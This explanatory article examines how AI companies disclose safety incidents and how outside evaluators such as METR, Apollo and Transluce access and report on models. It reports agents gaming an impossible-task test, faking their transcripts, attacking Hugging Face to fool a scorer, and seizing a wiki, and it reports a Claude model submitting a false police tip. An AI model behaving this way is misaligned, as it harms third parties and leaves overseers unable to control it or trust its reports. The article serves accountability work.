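Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident, which staff found only while gathering transcripts for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and on September 9 the company reported that it had found no other cases as serious as the four. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on August 31, describes a new monitor that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model unexpectedly gets internet access during a test.

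On the night of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted a false tip, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and making purchases, among other things, but did not cover submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. The incident came to light only in late September.

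Anthropic was the first to make the incident public, on October 9, in a report that also covered cases in which Claude had run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged that these cases had done little harm and did not name the organisations involved. Much of the timeline comes from the police statement in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026). The police called the two-month delay "in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the incident and another nine to tell the police, so better monitoring could have saved more than two months, while a strict deadline for telling victims would have saved at most nine days.

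### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

In July, OpenAI said it was holding back details because its investigation was not finished. This reason has some merit, since Anthropic had to correct a report it published quickly. The report, dated July 30, described the three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by Claude, mainly because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that its targets were real. The error in the first account had made the company look better, and Anthropic blamed the account's overconfidence partly on its wish to disclose quickly.

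A company that is still investigating an incident has reason to delay its explanation, but it can publish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it and published its full report five weeks later. It could have announced the wiki incident just as briefly. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. That may be true, but it does not explain why OpenAI published no separate notice.

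Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged any investigation.

In October, Anthropic withheld names and details to avoid revealing weaknesses in other organisations' systems that attackers could exploit, and because those organisations had asked it to. These are good reasons to leave a name out of a publication, but they don't justify failing to tell the affected organisation. Anthropic told victims within three days in July, but took nine days in the Philadelphia case. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic notified all the federal, state and local agencies involved in the October cases and briefed the White House, which may explain the extra time.

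Commercial secrecy could plausibly explain some of the gaps in OpenAI's technical report, such as the missing instructions to the agents, though OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about them. It is a poor explanation for why the report omits the date when OpenAI's staff first saw the German wiki, because a competitor would gain very little from knowing it.

**There is no standard for what to disclose.** OpenAI said this after the Reuters story, adding that the wiki incident resembled others it had already described. Twelve days later it published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which models act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was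 also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. A week earlier, Anthropic had promised regular reports, with clear criteria for what it would publish and when.

If a company can write such a framework in twelve days, the lack of one was not much of an obstacle. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws do not cover events like the wiki takeover, and that expanded laws would last longer than a voluntary promise.

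Ruth's finding would probably fall outside a scheme like OpenAI's. Her model did not misbehave in OpenAI's sense, because it gave her the help with a virus that she had asked for. Readers would learn of the finding from the system card unless her company chooses to write about it separately, and her colleagues have nine days to decide how much to include in the card.

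## What may invited outside evaluators see and publish?

Ruth's company could show her full result to an outside evaluator, who could then tell the public whether the system card summarizes it fairly. Several AI companies now allow similar outside reviews. The company grants access to its models, records and staff. In exchange, the evaluator promises confidentiality and gives the company some control over the published report.

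According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the material behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators and has them share evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations.

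An outside evaluator must keep secrets much as an employee does. METR (2026), for instance, sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it or which company made it, and they refer to the model by codename.

### Testers hired one at a time

Red-teamers hired individually have a weaker position. Companies do not usually publish these contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how long the duty of secrecy lasts or whether it has an exception for dangers to the public. Testers themselves have revealed a few terms. David Relman's agreement, for instance, kept him from naming the company, so readers of his story in The New York Times could not check the system card to see whether the company had reported his finding.

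Under terms like Google DeepMind's, the company's own experts write the reports. If Ruth were a contract tester on such terms, she would deliver her transcripts and have no say in whether the card mentioned that the model helped in six of ten further tries. An organisation such as METR can at least negotiate before it starts work and tell the public what it agreed to.

### Four companies and a silent exit

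In February 2026, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

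METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that AI agents at the time could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but that these would not withstand serious security measures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

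None of the four companies could block the public report, an advance over earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft as notice one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

Each company could also redact or anonymise its own information, and could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the release of that information. A company whose private report was alarming would have had the strongest reason to leave. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed to the end, but readers cannot rule out that a fifth company started and left.

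### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let three researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI commented on four drafts in those four weeks.

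The agreement listed seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the ExploitGym test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym and set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts METR read were from July 7 or later. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how deeply the agents had compromised its systems, and how good its own investigation was. The agreement also left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which METR had argued in July an independent investigation could also examine. Nine days after METR published, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki.

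#### How the evidence grew

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first gave METR about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, then added about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, so METR tested how complete they were. It took random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate, looked for each message's author in the transcripts, and found that most of the authors were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

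METR recorded this limitation in its draft, and OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. When METR repeated its test with 100 messages, it found the exact action behind 93 of them. It estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The additional transcripts changed the findings. The researchers didn't learn until the third visit that agents had successfully faked entries in their own records. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, they would have had to publish without that discovery or not publish at all.

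#### What METR made public

OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of the internal-only model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that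 they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. OpenAI was not running the check they were trying to evade.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked commands, where the recorded command or result differed from the one on the agent's computer. All the faking METR saw consisted of small, obvious tests, but METR warned that it might have missed subtler cases. It also searched for agents that had thought of alerting a human to what was going on, and found between three and six, none of which did so.

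#### What METR could not see or print

The outside researchers could not run the internal-only model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The outside researchers also had no direct access to OpenAI's data and had to request each set. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom METR described as forthcoming.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed certain figures, details of method, and some context about how it had trained and used the internal-only model. METR needed OpenAI's permission to publish any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the engagement.

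METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. It left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR found that this model made errors and uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. The estimates also depend on definitions: at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under METR's strict definition, but looser definitions in earlier drafts gave about 50%. The figures are good enough to establish the scale of the incident, but any one percentage is too uncertain to rely on.

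### A disagreement with Anthropic

METR's most intrusive investigation examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Such a speedup could bring dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

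On November 5, METR published two documents. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a pace near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered what the company had told the public in August. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

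The argument was about whether AI had doubled the pace of research progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarised the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

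*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic expressed less confidence in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the company's "less than two". Both phrases are accurate for 1.97, but "less than two" would leave a reader thinking that the threshold was still some way off.

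Without METR's access, the public would not have known that the company had two versions of how confident it was. Still, readers must take much of METR's wider conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

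Readers can examine Anthropic's index of test scores. Using that index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might be less persuaded.

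Secrecy also meant that only some of METR's own staff had seen the unredacted assessment. Cotra, a staff member who had not, used the public version to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The filing therefore does not settle whether the mid-July models had crossed it.

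METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the company's February report. METR (2026) wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. By then, other evidence had appeared, including METR's own tests, which indicated that the model was incapable of research in key areas.

### The terms compared

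Another review shows that the formal terms are a poor guide to what a company will remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole publication, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it lost most of its best evidence to redactions. The likeliest explanation is that Jurkovic and colleagues had read only the internal risk report, while the November team had seen training data that a competitor would want.

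| | Frontier Risk Report (Feb–Mar 2026) | Hugging Face investigation (Jul–Aug 2026) | Misalignment review (Oct 2026) | Research acceleration (Aug–Nov 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **Scope** | Whether internal agents could start rogue deployments | Seven questions about one incident | One section of the August risk report | How far AI speeds up research, and one section of the August risk report |
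| **Access** | Top internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, nine researchers; no use of the main model | The internal risk report only | The private risk report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews |
| **Payment** | METR's standard policy is to take none | None; about $400,000 of free model use | METR's standard policy is to take none | None; free model use |
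| **Power to redact** | Each company, over its own non-public information | OpenAI, over any non-public information except general scope and terms | Anthropic, over any part | Anthropic, over any non-public information |
| **Known redactions** | Some supporting detail, which METR did not consider highly relevant | All but 30 passages of raw reasoning; training details, some figures and methods | None | A majority of the most informative evidence |
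| **Control over publication** | No approval right; silent exit until a company approved disclosures | OpenAI reviewed drafts and approved non-public material | Anthropic could veto | METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions existed |

### Reading a redaction summary statement

METR puts a redaction summary statement at the top of such reports to explain whether the company removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. In the Hugging Face report, METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text noted. In the November assessment, METR used the statement to warn that most of the best evidence is missing.

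With a statement of this kind, readers know that someone outside the company has seen the missing material and judged whether it matters, which is much better than an unexplained gap. The statement may also discourage the company from redacting heavily, since the evaluator would give public notice of it.

Some evaluators give more detail about redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted original and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR staff member Sato wrote in reply to an online question that METR had taken out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this had affected the conclusions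 or the tone.

The weak point is the word "important", because the evaluator decides what counts as important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave up a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and did not mention them in the statement because it judged that they were not highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. But someone trying to understand why OpenAI's internal-only model behaved so badly would very much want the missing details of its training, even though METR could answer its seven questions without publishing them.

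A statement also covers only what the company showed the evaluator and later removed. Readers cannot learn from it about documents the company never handed over, questions the agreement excluded, or a participant that left silently. It does not cover changes of wording either. METR disclosed separately that it had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI.

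### Dependence on goodwill

A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator again. One reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

METR had largely conceded the point in the summary. It wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. The summary therefore gives the public little help in judging which of the four was the least safe.

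The Hugging Face investigators made a similar admission in a footnote. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

Both times, METR replied that it stood by its claims and conclusions. It also argued that the engagements set useful precedents, and said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. The admissions count in METR's favour, since few readers would have discovered the problems otherwise. But METR had admitted to leaving things out, and standing by its claims doesn't address that, because a report can be more lenient than the evidence warrants even if every sentence in it is accurate.

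Money is less of a problem for METR, which is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. No AI company can bankrupt it by cancelling a contract. However, donations can't buy access to an unreleased model, and METR can evaluate little inside a company that refuses to let it in.

The November review is the best evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticize it bluntly. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account three weeks after the company announced it was giving METR employee-like access. But Anthropic had just publicly committed to stronger outside assessment, so shutting METR out would have been embarrassing. A company that had made no such commitment could have ended the relationship with little embarrassment.

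*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views and identify weak evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. Cotra considers the Hugging Face report fairly close to this ideal, even though it left out the prompts METR gave its AI assistants. The November assessment falls well short of it because Anthropic would not let METR publish the evidence.

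Cotra's proposal therefore still needs the companies' consent, but Congress could demand information without it. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the November assessment at all, but he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and urged lawmakers to ask for the full report.

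## What changes when outside evaluators work inside the company?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access close to an employee's. These evaluators would not have to wait for a company to hand over documents, as METR had to after the Hugging Face break-in. The agreements OpenAI announced in November give evaluators considerably less access.

### Why test before the model is finished?

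Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before release, using its final checkpoint, the version a company saves at the end of training. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

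The facts of the incident support Apollo. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so it wasn't due for a pre-release test. METR (2026) did test the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of software tasks, and published the results on June 26, after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had approved them. About two weeks later, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack. A score on software tasks can't show whether a company has properly isolated its agents.

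Apollo gives three reasons why late testing is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, when the model might start a rogue deployment or corrupt the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. An evaluator inside the company can question staff about the procedures and examine how the model behaved in ordinary work, when there were fewer signs of a test.

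Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had a stake in the conclusion. But others had made the same argument earlier, and the Hugging Face incident is evidence for it that is hard to dismiss.

### The promises of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported it on September 12. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access".

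Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators should be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, speak directly to employees, and report incidents.

The other commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, a signatory, companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could meet it by hiring an auditor and showing it very little.

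METR or Apollo could hardly have sued for access based on an essay or a post on X, since neither is a contract. The accord is also a pledge. A company could give such a promise more force in California by writing it into its safety framework, because SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks.

OpenAI gave more detail on September 22, saying that outside groups would assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had still not named a partner or set terms of access. OpenAI published principles for the work the same day. Assessors would examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. They would check the evidence and whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case. Constantin (2026) noted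 in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

### The four agreements of November

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally, and Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory. All four are to look at how models behave and how well OpenAI's safeguards work. None is assigned to check a biological result like Ruth's.

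| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed only provisionally | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
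| **Duration** | Four months | None found | None found | Six weeks from early December |
| **Staff** | Six | Interpretability researchers, number not found | Number not found | Number not found; OpenAI must approve each person |
| **Access announced** | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers | Model internals | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
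| **Payment** | No fee found; OpenAI supplies computing power | No terms found | METR's standard policy is to take none | None; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks |
| **Redaction** | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No terms found | No terms found | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
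| **Publication** | Two public reports | Findings as the work proceeds | No terms found | One public report, with nothing on internal-only models |

METR's first assessment covers reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked much like contract work but welcomed it.

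OpenAI's protocols for the programme include a procedure for settling disputes. Transluce has published the most complete account of how this and the other terms apply to its work.

### A finding about an internal-only model

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what its staff may do during their six weeks on OpenAI's premises. Suppose Omar, an invented member of the team, examines OpenAI's test for deception, which an internal-only model has passed in 100 transcripts. Omar reads the model's raw reasoning and finds that in 12 of the transcripts, the model planned to mislead the user and the test missed it.

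Omar wants to know whether the same thing happened during training, so he asks for more transcripts. OpenAI decides whether he gets them. If it refuses, Transluce can take the disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't settle it, Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

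Transluce then writes its report, over which it has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report before release and may request redactions. The agreement also forbids Transluce to publish any results related to internal-only models, which rules out Omar's 12 transcripts. He could run the same test on a released model, and if it failed there too, Transluce could publish that result. If the fault appeared only in the internal-only model, Transluce could not include it in the report.

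Transluce's complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Ruth has no guarantee that her own report would reach the committee. Its part-time members would still have to understand what Omar had found and press OpenAI to act on it.

This restriction covers the kind of model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI has a plausible reason for it, because results on an unreleased model may show competitors what they are about to face. That reason weakens once a model has caused harm outside the company, and it may also weaken when the model goes on sale. In contract excerpts published in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a model counted as non-public only if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed publication date. Transluce's summary leaves open whether its own restriction ends the same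 way.

### The right to describe the limits

Those 2025 excerpts also show how much evaluators have gained. An assessor then needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and the terms of the agreement were confidential, so it could not freely tell readers how little it had seen.

Apollo Research and Transluce can now describe their working conditions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and presents it as an essential part of the agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, and it may explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce may publicly disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

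Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions in which evaluators should work. If all four organisations did so, readers could compare the agreements without piecing together announcements and posts on X. Neither the standard nor the right to describe limits requires OpenAI to give evaluators more access, but both make it harder for a company to advertise a shallow review as a deep one.

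### Can an employee talk to an embedded evaluator?

At OpenAI, Ruth could not walk over to an evaluator's desk and explain in confidence what she has found. Apollo's staff may talk to employees whom the company has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who fears retaliation would therefore identify herself to the company by asking to talk.

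Apollo also can't use information from conversations with employees in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and confirmation would protect readers from office rumour. But OpenAI decides whether to confirm information that embarrasses it. If it declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, though readers still wouldn't learn what the employee said.

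OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This would help an evaluator who already knew whom to ask for, but it would do little for a frightened employee no evaluator had heard of.

### Waiting periods and conflicts of interest

OpenAI's protocols provide for a responsible disclosure period, which gives the company time to fix a fault before the evaluator publishes it. The delay makes sense for a fault that someone could exploit in the meantime, such as a way around a monitor. But when a release is near, a long period could keep an evaluator from warning the public until after the launch.

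The protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, which generally stop people from moving straight from evaluating a company to working for it, or the reverse. Without a cool-off period, an evaluator might go easy on a company that could soon offer them a job.

OpenAI can screen the staff Transluce proposes, checking for conflicts of interest as well as for security and confidentiality. As the company under review, OpenAI has reason to keep out someone who works for a competitor, but it could use the same approval power to exclude a persistent critic.

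Conflicts of interest can also involve whole organisations. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is decent evidence of independence, but an evaluator is in an awkward position if its client might one day buy it.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Outside evaluators do not yet have the same access as employees. Transluce, one of the participants, wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which he found plausible, and that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

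Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, helped discover the agents' messages on the German wiki. She told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without Slack access, an evaluator who saw only selected records and spoke only to approved researchers might never hear of an exchange like the one in June, when on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym test could continue despite an alarm.

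OpenAI defends the pilot as a first phase. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The defence has some merit. A company has reason to test its security arrangements with a few people before opening more of its systems, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI deserved credit for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to.

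#### Apollo's complaint

In early December, Apollo reported that even the announced access was shrinking. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had taken the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the *initial* access the company had intended to give. Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

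Apollo is supposed to assess four claims in two stages:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about it, that reasoning would be detectable.

Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the gap, because Apollo's first report covers only training. It does not explain all of it, since the access OpenAI announced for the first stage already included several models, their checkpoints and the company's monitoring systems. One part of one model's training would be too little to support even the first claim for OpenAI's models in general, and it would have almost no bearing on the third, which is about internal use. In a memo, Nightingale similarly judged the access insufficient to assess the claims.

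Apollo had already considered the original terms too weak for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo went ahead anyway. The talks were continuing on December 5, so OpenAI may yet widen the access. Outsiders cannot check either side's account of what they agreed privately. Still, the public learned of the disagreement within three weeks of the announcement, well before any report was due. Apollo would have had much more trouble raising it under the 2025 confidentiality terms.

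The pilot also matters to OpenAI's case against government-led oversight. Faisal notes that the company has resisted such oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and has offered outside organisations like Apollo as the alternative. Lawmakers have less reason to accept that alternative if the company can narrow the review after announcing it.

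### How far has Anthropic carried out its own pledge?

Anthropic has gone further. On October 15 it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. It was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which developed a widely used test of models' virology skills and could probably make sense of a result like Ruth's. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

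METR's November assessment of research acceleration, which publicly disagreed with Anthropic, is the best evidence that the access is real. But METR had started that work a month before the pledge, so the access did not result entirely from the pledge. Anthropic also redacted so much of the report that it was less open than METR's access. Amodei promised that the access would be permanent, but it is impossible to judge that after less than three months.

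Accenture's role is harder to assess. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red-teaming Anthropic's models and testing their safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

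Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a finding that frightened those customers would hurt that business.

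## What must companies report to governments?

A legal duty to report applies whether or not a company has invited embedded evaluators in, and whether or not anyone like Ruth speaks up. California has imposed one since January 2026, the European Union has one under its AI Act, and New York's begins on January 1, 2027. These duties mostly concern harm that has already happened, so a company can learn a great deal about a dangerous model without having to file an incident report with any government.

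### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Stricter duties apply to large developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

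- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

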